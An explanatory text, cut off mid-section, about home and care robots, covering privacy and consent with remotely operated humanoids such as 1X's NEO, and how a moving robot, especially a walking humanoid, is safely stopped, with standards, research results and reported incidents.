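Blurring hides a person but not the letters on the table, as SMARTmania points out. It also does not mask sound, and 1X lists four microphones among NEO's parts. A no-go zone is a firmer protection because it does not depend on software recognising a person in every frame, but the robot will never clean a bathroom that it may not enter. It also gives no protection outside the zone, so someone who falls ill on the sofa is in full view of the operator unless somebody ends the session.

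The owner can also be the remote operator. 1X advertises that customers can pilot their NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. An owner could use this to check that the stove is off, but it also lets one member of a household walk a camera around the home while another is there. Requiring the owner's approval for remote operation doesn't protect other members of the household when the owner is the operator.

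### What the owner agrees to

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the individual who places the order, and that person declares that he or she has read and consents to the company's privacy policy. The terms of sale come later, when a robot is available. Until then the customer can hold 1X to little, because the pre-order terms describe all product information on the site as a general illustration, not a warranty. A buyer who cares about the promise to blur people needs it to be in the terms of sale.

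1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the customer accepts with the pre-order, covers the company's website and "other interactions with us". It lists names, payment details and browsing behaviour, but does not mention a robot's cameras or microphones, or other people in the home. It also says that 1X does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which may be true of the website, but a robot in a family home will film children every day. 1X had no robots to deliver when it wrote the policy, and it would need a different document before anyone could give informed consent to living with a robot.

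In an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety. The company says it does not build a profile of the owner or sell the data, and that owners can always opt out. SMARTmania adds that the robot works without data sharing. Even when NEO acts alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, but 1X says it does not store this data.

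Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder, has presented the arrangement less neutrally, as a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes so that the robot can improve, SMARTmania reports. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes his view of privacy as a sliding scale, on which the robot works better for owners who give up more data. Owners may therefore hesitate to opt out, though 1X's statements do not make sharing compulsory.

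An owner who opts out of training still accepts a live operator seeing her home whenever she books a session. Opting out can keep later sessions out of the model, but it probably can't remove data that 1X has already used. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027. In Europe, sharing data until the owner objects would not count as consent, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. 1X could try to rely on another legal basis, but it would be better to ask owners to opt in before their first session.

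Owners who agree to recording also have little control over what later happens to the images. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some of them shared images in closed groups on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot and the labelling company called this a breach of contract, but outsiders had already seen the photographs. 1X uses its own employees as operators, which may reduce the risk but doesn't determine who else can view stored recordings.

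### The people who did not place the order

1X's pre-order terms and privacy policy require nothing from the owner's partner, children, guests or cleaner. Each of them can still refuse something, but mostly by asking the owner.

A partner has the strongest position. He can object before the robot arrives, insist on no-go zones and refuse to be at home during sessions. He can cancel a session himself only if the owner shares the app. Otherwise he has no control over the robot and can only try to influence the owner. Couples already settle such matters about other devices, often badly. A rule that both adults must approve each session would cost 1X very little to build.

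A child can't give full consent, so a parent decides. But the parent also wants the laundry folded, and may overlook a child who doesn't want a stranger watching her play. McGee lists images of children among the sensitive data such a robot collects. If a child is old enough to say that she dislikes the robot in her room, her parents should mark the room as a no-go zone. They can still use the robot in the rest of the home.

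A dinner guest has less control than the host. 1X promises that NEO will open doors for guests from the first day, so its cameras may capture her before her host greets her. According to SMARTmania, the company's own example of a job for an Expert is preparing a dinner with guests. If the Expert is still connected when she arrives, she can ask the host to end the session, sit in another room or leave. She cannot see 1X's settings, and she may not want to start the evening with a complaint.

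Sleeper, who lives with a NEO, told Koetsier that having new people over is "probably the weirdest thing", and that his friends' girlfriends take longest to get used to the robot. He took this as feedback on the design. He also said that people find the robot normal within a few minutes. He may be right, but getting used to a camera is different from agreeing to it, and a friendlier-looking robot would make visitors less likely to object without giving them any more say.

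A cleaner is the person least able to refuse, because she may lose the work if she does. She often comes while the owner is out, which is also a convenient time for a remote session. Her employer should tell her about the robot before she takes the job and schedule sessions for days when she isn't there.

It is uncertain how many people would object. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a home robot that learns from their data, and 870 answered. Of these, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 thought it sounded awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to let NEO train in their home. Respondents chose to take part and the answers were jokey, so the poll is weak evidence of public opinion, but it does suggest that a host should not assume a guest's agreement.

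In most households, it would be enough for the owner to book sessions for times when nobody else is home, or to ask whoever is there. If a guest objects, the robot can wait in another room. This approach is harder to follow if the owner needs the robot's help to eat.

### Assent, dissent and decisions by others

Suppose a man with dementia lives with his daughter, who has bought a robot to help him wash. He can say whether he wants a bath now, but he cannot keep in mind who might be looking through the robot's camera. He lacks the capacity to consent to the whole arrangement, but he still has preferences about it.

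Assent is a sign that a person who cannot give informed consent is willing, such as holding out his arm to be washed. Dissent is a sign that he is unwilling, such as saying no, turning his head, stiffening, crying or pushing the robot away. Proxy consent is permission from someone with authority to decide for him, such as a relative with a power of attorney. A proxy can try to decide as he would have done (substituted judgement) or choose what seems best for him now (best interests). These approaches may conflict, for example when a man who hated gadgets all his life might be safer with a robot.

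Supported decision-making is meant to let the father decide for himself. A supporter picks a time when he is alert, shows him the robot, explains one thing at a time and helps him express a choice. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to give disabled people access to such support. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. The daughter could let her father watch the robot wash her own arm, then ask whether he would like the same. If he can decide about the washing but not about the recordings, she should act as his proxy only for the recordings.

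Proxy consent allows a robot to offer help, but should not allow it to carry on against resistance. Medical research already has a similar rule. Under the same Act, researchers must not do anything to a person without capacity if he appears to object, by signs of resistance or otherwise, unless they are protecting him from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the study, they must withdraw him without delay.

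When the man pushes the robot away, it should stop washing him, gently move its arm back and call a carer, whatever his reason for pushing. He may be in pain, cold or frightened by the noise, or he may think the bath is over. The carer can look for these causes, offer a towel and ask him again in simple words. If he pushes the robot away a second time, the carer washes him by hand or leaves the bath until later. Waiting is fine on most days, but if he is sitting in soiled clothes, someone has to act, and that decision should be made by a carer who can comfort him and be held accountable for it.

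Suppose a robot bathes a man with dementia whose daughter consented on his behalf. If the robot stops whenever he pushes it away, it will sometimes interrupt a bath he was enjoying. That wastes a few minutes, but ignoring a real refusal means holding on to a frightened man. Refusal is harder to recognize when he sits still, because dementia often brings apathy and he may have stopped expecting anyone to respond. Carers should therefore look for signs that he is willing and keep a record of refusals. If he pushes the robot away at most baths, he has refused the robot, and his daughter should reconsider her consent.

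A man with dementia who struggles while a robot bathes him may have asked for the robot himself years earlier, because he could not bear the thought of a stranger washing him. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that choices people make while competent should govern their care after they lose that competence. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the person who now exists to the values of someone he no longer remembers being. The man's earlier wish supports offering the robot first, and perhaps having his daughter take over instead of a stranger, but it is a poor reason to continue the bath while he struggles.

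### Studies with older people

Relatives and the people they care for can disagree about whether they want a robot. Rosalie Wang and colleagues found this in *Robots to assist daily activities* (2017), a study of ten people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and their family carers. A robot prompted each person through the steps of washing their hands and making tea, while a researcher controlled it remotely and the carer watched. The researchers then interviewed the person and the carer separately. The people with Alzheimer's could see uses for such a robot and were open to the idea, but did not want one. The carers saw more uses, and several would have liked one.

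A short trial with ten pairs cannot show how common the disagreement is. The finding still matters for proxy consent, because the carer who signs may also be the person the robot relieves. Relieving an exhausted daughter is a legitimate reason to try a robot, but it is distinct from her father's wishes. Interviewing the two people separately, as Wang and colleagues did, is a good way to avoid confusing these reasons.

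*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2017), by Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with a total of 123 older people, informal carers and professional carers. The groups discussed stories in which an older person and others disagreed about how a robot should behave. Participants tended to put the older person's autonomy ahead of other values such as safety, with some exceptions. They favoured persuasion, negotiation and compromise, and thought that an agreement made before the robot entered the home could help settle later disputes.

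These participants were judging invented cases. People may defend a fictional neighbour's right to ignore a robot but feel differently when their own mother ignores one. Their preference for persuasion also doesn't settle how long a robot may keep trying, and a robot can repeat a reminder every ten minutes without the tiredness or embarrassment that would stop a person. An advance agreement should therefore set how many reminders the robot may give before it drops the subject.

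A much larger trial shows what a person might lose by refusing a companion robot. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), Wendy Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned 28 care homes in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. In the first group, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had usual care. Residents given PARO did better than those given usual care on some measures of mood and agitation. Compared with residents given the inactive seal, they did better only on engagement.

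A resident who dislikes PARO can therefore have a soft toy instead and probably miss little apart from some engagement. The trial provides less evidence about refusal, because turning away from the seal would lower a resident's engagement score whether she was bored or objecting. Future trials should count objections separately.

### Whether robot care frees people or confines them

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots in aged care would probably replace human contact and that they cannot supply the recognition and respect people need from carers. Amanda and Noel Sharkey set out a wider range of risks in *Granny and the robots* (2012), including loss of control, privacy and personal liberty. The reasoning that lets a robot switch off a forgotten cooker, which seems harmless, could also let it confine its user at home by blocking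 the front door because they might fall outside.

The people who run the robot can also use it to confine someone. A care home could use it to keep residents in their chairs until staff are free. Relatives could use its reports to decide that a parent should no longer live alone, so the parent has to behave well in front of it.

Defenders reply that dependence on human carers already confines people. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued in *Robot caregivers* (2010) that robots could expand the freedom of both those who need care and those who provide it. Someone who cannot get out of bed without help has to get up when the carer arrives. Some people would also rather have a machine than a stranger help them wash or use the toilet.

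Henry Evans, an American who is quadriplegic and unable to speak after a stroke, is the best example of a person controlling a robot that touches him. *Robots for Humanity* (2013), by Tiffany Chen and colleagues, describes how he operated PR2, a large two-armed robot on wheels, through a computer that tracked his head movements. He used it to scratch an itch and shave his face. He chose when and where it touched him, and he could stop it.

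Evans operated his robot himself, whereas the robots that worry the Sharkeys act on someone else's judgement of what is good for the user. This difference explains much of the dispute, and both sides can be right about the robots they have in mind. Neither has much evidence about long-term care, since Evans is one determined man with a research team supporting him and the guard at the front door is a thought experiment. A person who can direct a robot has a strong claim to one, even if others find it cold. The critics' warnings carry more weight for someone who cannot, because the robot will follow priorities set by whoever configured it.

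A robot that helps someone live without carers can also make her dependent on the company behind it. 1X's product page for NEO describes the robot as autonomous by default, but in an early press trial a person controlled its every movement. 1X expects to need fewer operators as its software improves. For now, an owner who could not manage without NEO would depend on 1X's staff for the harder chores and would have to let them see her home.

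### What a real alternative would require

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe wanted people in care to be able to choose a human being over a robot. They have that choice only if a carer is available. Suppose a care home uses a robot to lift 20 residents each morning, and five of them refuse it. If each lift takes two carers ten minutes, the home must find 100 minutes of staff time every morning, which it will not have if it cut its staff when it bought the robot.

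A carer must also be able to come within a tolerable time, including at night, and do the same job safely, so the home has to keep its hoists and keep staff in practice with them. A resident who refuses the robot should not pay more, lose other services or have to justify herself each time, and she should know all this before the robot first comes to her bed. Managers can time how long residents wait for a carer after refusing. If residents wait ten minutes for the robot and two hours for a carer, most of them will accept the robot whether or not they wanted it.

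People who prefer the robot also need a choice. A disabled woman who directs her own robot should not lose it because an insurer decides that a weekly carer is cheaper, or because the manufacturer ends its support. When a father's only carer at home is his exhausted daughter, the alternative to the robot has to come from outside the household, through respite care or a visiting service. If nobody provides it, neither he nor his daughter has really been free to refuse the robot.

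## How a moving robot is stopped

People may need to stop a moving robot, whether they agreed to it or had no real choice about it. Factory workers do this with a large red button. Engineers have spent decades making that button dependable on machines bolted to the floor, and much of what they learned also works for robots on wheels, but it works badly for robots that walk.

### From the button to the brakes

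If a robot arm packing boxes beside a worker closes its gripper on her sleeve, she can hit the emergency stop with her free hand. This control overrides all the robot's other functions and halts dangerous movement.

Pressing the button opens two contacts, each on a separate circuit. A safety controller, a small computer reserved for this job, reads both circuits and compares them. If either circuit opens, the controller opens two contactors, the heavy switches that feed power to the motors. Either contactor can cut the power alone. Electricity normally holds the brakes in the arm's joints open against springs, so when the power is cut, the springs close the brakes and the arm stops.

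Engineers double the parts because a contact can weld shut, and with a single circuit nobody might notice until someone needed the stop button. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, quote a calculation by Siemens, their employer, that gives a chain of this kind 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years of continuous running. The figure is based on component data, so it doesn't account for problems such as a button hidden behind a pallet.

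The safety circuit is separate from the robot's main software because that software may be what made someone press the stop button. If the program that plans the arm's movements has frozen, a stop command that has to pass through it may never arrive. The main software is also large and changes with every update, and nobody can check a learned controller line by line. A safety controller runs a short program that engineers can test thoroughly and then lock. Ding and colleagues applied this rule strictly to their own robot. Its laser sensor stopped it in front of obstacles, but they did not count the sensor as a safeguard in their safety assessment because nobody had established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the robot's other systems.

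### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the machine's power. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, explains the categories for an arm. The last column of the table applies them to a humanoid in mid-stride.

| Category | Power to the motors | Robot arm | Walking humanoid |
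|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path | Falls |
| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then cut | Slows down along its programmed path, then locks | Stops on its feet, then falls unless something supports it |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | Stops and holds its position | Stands for as long as its balance software works |

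Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so an arm uses it when its own control system develops a fault. Category 1 is gentler, but both end with the brakes locking the arm in place. A robot that lifts patients therefore needs a separate way to lower them, such as a hand crank or a slow powered descent that a nurse controls.

Many motor drives now have the first two categories built in. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 0 to "safe torque off", in which the drive's electronics prevent the motor from producing turning force. It matches category 1 to a timed version that lets the motor slow down first.

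### Emergency stops, protective stops and pauses

A person triggers an emergency stop, while a sensor triggers a protective stop. The sensor is often a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. The robot stops when someone breaks one of the beams. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing robots in workplaces, requires both kinds of stop, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The emergency stop must end all the machine's hazardous functions, and the protective stop must end those the sensor guards against.

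Engineers grade the reliability of such functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. By default, ISO 10218-2 requires level c for the emergency stop and the stricter level d for the protective stop. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a page from a robot's technical manual, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. This probably explains why its required level is lower, even though people reach for the red button in a crisis. The button helps only if someone notices the danger in time and has a hand free. The worker with the caught sleeve was lucky in both respects, but a light curtain would have stopped the arm before it reached her.

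A pause in an app is an ordinary command. It travels from the phone over a wireless network, perhaps through a company's servers, to the robot's main software, and it can fail at any of these points. It usually has no performance level. Depending on the design, the robot may start again when another user presses "resume", whereas after an emergency stop it has to stay still until someone releases the button and deliberately resets the system. A pause is good enough to make a household robot wait while a guest walks past, but it should never be the only way to stop a machine that can hurt someone.

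### How much room a stop needs

A robot keeps moving for a moment after the stop signal, and so does a person walking towards it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets a protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. According to Universal Robots, much of the specification is now in ISO 10218-1, the standard for robot arms themselves. ISO (2025) published the third edition in February 2025.

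The distance is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it is detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

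If the robot takes time T_r to react and T_s to brake, and loses speed evenly as it brakes, the first three terms are:

S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s)

S_r = v_r × T_r

S_s = v_r × T_s ÷ 2

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. The formula divides by two because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its original speed as it stops.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed the specification assumes when nobody measures it. The robot is moving towards her at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. In those 0.5 seconds she covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and another 0.2 while braking. The required separation is therefore 1.1 metres, before any allowance for reach and sensor error.

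These times are realistic. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used a robot that took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's movement accounted for 0.85 metres of the separation distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a total distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at half a metre per second.

Most of the 1.1 metres comes from the person's walking, but slowing the robot still shortens the distance because a slower robot stops sooner, leaving the person less time to approach. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot in the example needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and the distance falls to 0.58 metres. This is why many robots slow down as someone comes closer instead of running at full speed until they have to stop.

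The result depends on the accuracy of the inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, uses the same terms for a UR10e arm and gets 0.236 metres, again without the allowances for reach and for the person's position. It assumes that the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres. An arm that braked at a constant rate from that speed in that time would travel 250 millimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. Constant braking is also a simplification, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) shows, and a robot that loses most of its speed late in the stop travels further.

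The allowance for reach depends on the sensor. According to Ding and colleagues, a related standard, ISO 13855, sets the allowance for a light curtain by subtracting 14 millimetres from the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect and multiplying the result by eight. If that smallest object is 30 millimetres, the curtain has to stand another 128 millimetres away.

A light curtain stops the robot whenever someone crosses a fixed line, even if the arm is at the far end of its workspace. If cameras or other sensors track people continuously, the robot can keep working with someone as little as 0.2 metres away and can restart after a stop once that person has moved away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). This saves space and reduces interruptions, but the system must locate the person at every moment, which is harder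 in a kitchen than in a factory cell.

The assumed walking speed also fits factories better than homes. A child running at 3 metres per second would need 1.8 metres in the example above, which is more free space than many kitchens have. The formula cannot be used for a robot that washes or lifts people, because the robot has to touch them. Engineers instead limit such a robot's force and pressure so that contact does no harm.

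### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of this assumes that a robot without power is harmless. An arm with its brakes on is in a safe state, meaning it endangers nobody, and it stays there without electricity or software. A humanoid stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

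They examined it with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, which carried a small cube between two points beside a conveyor in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarding the open side and an emergency stop button both fed a certified safety controller, which sent commands to the robot by radio. This safety equipment was conventional, but the stop command told the robot to halt and stand still instead of cutting its power.

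Detecting an intruder took 11 milliseconds, and the controller and its input module needed at most another 50. The radio message normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the robot's computer took up to 20 to process it. The robot itself, the part that no one could certify, was by far the slowest, taking between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. If the radio link fails and the system has to wait for a timeout, the same figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the depth of the robot's workspace.

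The robot can take a second to stop because it may have one foot in the air when the command arrives, and it has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly can tip it over.

Ding and colleagues also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials in one small space cannot establish a failure rate, but they do illustrate the sound principle that a robot should stop when it loses the signal from its safety controller.

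Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's halt to a category 1 stop, which cuts power once the machine is still. If the robot then stays powered to keep its balance, the halt looks more like category 2, but IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A humanoid that needs power to balance would therefore fall over if its emergency stop complied with the standard.

Other researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 a fallback controller, a separate program that takes over when someone presses stop and brings the robot to a standing pose. They recorded the robot doing a carrying task, replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, and triggered the stop at each one. They used the results to train a neural network to estimate the chance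 of a safe stop from the robot's current state. If the chance drops too low, the network can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a position where it can't stop safely.

In five new runs of the real robot, the network detected 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have failed, and it raised a false alarm at 30% of the safe moments. A factory manager might tolerate that many interruptions, but a person who relies on a robot for breakfast might switch the network off.

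In this task, most failed stops were collisions, not falls. The legs stood still, but the upper body hit something as it moved to the standing pose, because the fallback controller did not account for the surroundings. If someone presses stop because an arm is too close to her face, the arm may move again before it comes to rest, possibly towards her.

Sun and colleagues suggest that their network could meet SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade roughly equal to performance level d, because at its strictest setting it caught over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. That result doesn't justify the grade, because SIL 2 for machinery limits dangerous failures per hour, which can't be established from a percentage of correctly classified moments. At the same setting, the network also accepted only 62% of safe moments. Ding, who worked on both papers, is more cautious in the later one, where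 he and his colleagues say such a monitor gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

A robot sometimes cannot stop upright, for example when it is running or turning sharply. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents a system that decides, when the stop command arrives, whether the robot should try to stand or fall in a controlled way. In simulation, a G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recorded human movement. That is impressive for such varied movements, but it leaves more than 6,000 failures, and a controlled fall does more to protect the robot than a toddler beside it. A humanoid as tall as NEO can hit someone more than a metre and a half away just by toppling over, and the separation formula has no term for this.

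A robot could also squat or sit down before the power goes off, so that it no longer has to balance. This takes longer, so it suits a fault better than an emergency. Where there are no stairs, a robot with a wide, wheeled base avoids the need to balance, and a care home has little reason to buy a legged one.

### The standard in preparation

Existing ISO standards do not fully cover balancing robots in industrial settings. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that must balance actively, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO listed these gaps in the proposal for ISO 25785-1, a new standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

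Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a components manufacturer with staff in the working group. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting the committee's members on it. A wider vote and final approval must still follow, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028 if the timetable holds. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

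The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, a problem that older standards ignore. Novanta reports that the working group wants to set safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This is sensible while nobody knows the best way to stop a humanoid, but it does not settle how a manufacturer would prove that its balance software is reliable enough.

Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would not apply to most of the people in the cases that follow, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. For household robots, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, first published in 2014, more than a decade before 1X took its first orders for NEO.

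China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, as Liao Jiaxin (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*. Many of them will have reached their owners before there is an agreed way to stop them.

### Who can reach the stop

A stop is also useless if nobody nearby can find it or knows how to use it.

In March 2026, a video spread showing a humanoid robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The robot swung its arms over a table and knocked plates and chopsticks about while staff tried to hold it, but no one was hurt. The incident had happened a few weeks earlier (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). Three servers eventually pulled the robot away by a strap on its neck (The American Bazaar). One employee gripped it while looking at her phone,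 apparently to find the controls in the robot's app (Jacobs, *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*).

Haidilao said the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table, and the lack of space had affected its preprogrammed dance. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had switched on a more vigorous dance by mistake. Both accounts can be true, and neither involves a fault in the robot.

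The denial strengthens the case for a stop button. The robot worked as programmed and staff still had to drag it away from diners, so software that detects errors would not have stopped it. The American Bazaar identified the robot as apparently an AgiBot X2 and suggested that it may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. If so, brief training would have helped more than new technology. The diners had even less control, since they could only lean back and rely on the staff. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that the robot later went back to work with a slower dance and high-fives.

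Specialists had similar trouble that August at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. During a demonstration, a humanoid reportedly lost its remote-control connection, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to switch it off immediately, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. A Mint columnist writes that they had to pin it down to switch it off. Both accounts appear to rest on the video and social media posts, and neither includes an explanation from the manufacturer.

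In an earlier incident, a humanoid hanging from a crane thrashed about. One of its handlers explained in a post, quoted by Dynamic Business, that this happened because they had started its whole-body controller while its feet were off the ground. A robot on its back might thrash for the same reason, though nobody has confirmed this for the one in Beijing.

If the reports are right, two things failed there. Unlike the G1 in the Siemens tests, the robot did not stop when it lost its connection. And nobody could cut its power quickly, although that had become the safe thing to do because the robot was already on the floor and could not fall.

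The Mint columnist asks for a hardware switch that cuts the power to a robot's movements without relying on Wi-Fi or an app. This is right for a robot that is already on the floor, but it could make a walking robot fall on a child it is passing. A humanoid needs both a controlled halt and a power cut, or a single button with a safety circuit that selects between them based on the robot's posture. If the only switch is on the robot's back, someone has to reach past its arms to press it. A handheld or wall-mounted button would have let the restaurant's staff stop the robot from a few steps away.

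The third case concerns people who work for a robot manufacturer. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

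Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots. Gizmodo's *You must read this riveting whistleblower lawsuit about allegedly dangerous robots* summarises his claim in the suit that Figure at first seemed to cooperate but later more or less dropped the effort. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, lists the certification of the emergency stop among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. The law firm DDG adds that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and lost his job on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings.

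Figure denies all this. It told reporters that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*) and that it would show in court that his allegations were false (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). No ruling or settlement appears to have followed by December 2026.

Whatever the court finds, the dispute shows why certification matters to people beside a robot. An uncertified stop button may work perfectly, but they cannot know how often it would fail, and they should not have to find out when the robot is moving dangerously.

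### Public stop buttons and misuse

If anyone can press a robot's stop button, some people will misuse it. Teenagers will stop delivery robots to see what happens, and a thief might stop one to get at the parcel. A stopped robot may block the pavement until someone resets it, and a humanoid might fall over.

There is little published evidence on how common this would be. Ding and colleagues plan to measure how often their system stops without good reason, but only in a factory cell, where the people nearby are coworkers.

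Older machines offer some guidance. Escalators have stop buttons that any shopper can reach, and shops tolerate occasional pranks because the buttons help prevent injuries such as trapped fingers. On many trains, a passenger can pull an alarm, but the driver can delay braking until the train is out of a tunnel. In both cases, the designers accepted that people would misuse the control and reduced the harm it could do, and robot designers can do the same. Pranks are easy to foresee, and the draft of ISO 25785-1 already requires manufacturers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse.

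For a robot in a public place, the button that everyone can reach should therefore bring the robot to a controlled halt rather than cut its power. It should also alert a remote operator, who can look through the cameras, ask the person what is wrong, and restart the robot or move it out of the way. Staff would have a separate switch for cutting the power. If a company runs 100 delivery robots for ten hours a day, and people stop each one twice a day without good reason for three minutes each time, the company loses 1% of its robots' working time and needs roughly one more operator. The company could afford this, though it would be a nuisance.

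The weak point is the restart, because a hurried operator may send the robot off again while the person who stopped it still has a coat caught in its wheel. A second press of the stop button should therefore keep the robot still until someone comes in person. The operator must also respond to a stop within seconds, because a robot left blocking the pavement is dangerous too.

The argument from misuse is stronger for a robot that is holding up a patient. The patient and the staff should have the stop button, and a visitor who sees something wrong should call the staff. But the patient must be able to reach the button even with the robot's arms around her.

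## Whether a robot run by a learned model obeys an order to stop

A patient held by a robot may be unable to reach its stop button, and someone across the room may not have time to, so both are likely to shout "stop". The button works through its own circuit, but a shouted order usually has to pass through the robot's main software, much of which now consists of models trained on data.

### From the voice to the motors

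Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot soup across a kitchen when a child runs in and his grandmother shouts "stop". A microphone picks up her voice along with the noise of the extractor fan, and a speech-recognition program turns the sound into text. A language model, acting as a planner, uses the text to decide what the robot should do next. It sends an instruction to a learned controller, usually a vision-language-action model, which turns the instruction and camera images into movements. Google's latest planner for robots delegates movement to a controller in this way, as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

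A robot can fail to obey a spoken order to stop because its speech recognition system misses the order. In *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), a puzzle-solving robot arm accepts a spoken command only if the recogniser's confidence score is above 90% and the text is within two letters of the expected word. The system recognised 94% of commands. This strict test is reasonable for "start", but "stop" needs a looser one, because halting needlessly usually does less harm than failing to halt when ordered.

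A short, distinctive word makes a spoken order to stop easier for a robot to recognise. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each gave a robot arm 30 commands. The recogniser occasionally misheard long instructions but detected "stop" every time. However, a frightened grandmother may scream "no!" or the child's name instead.

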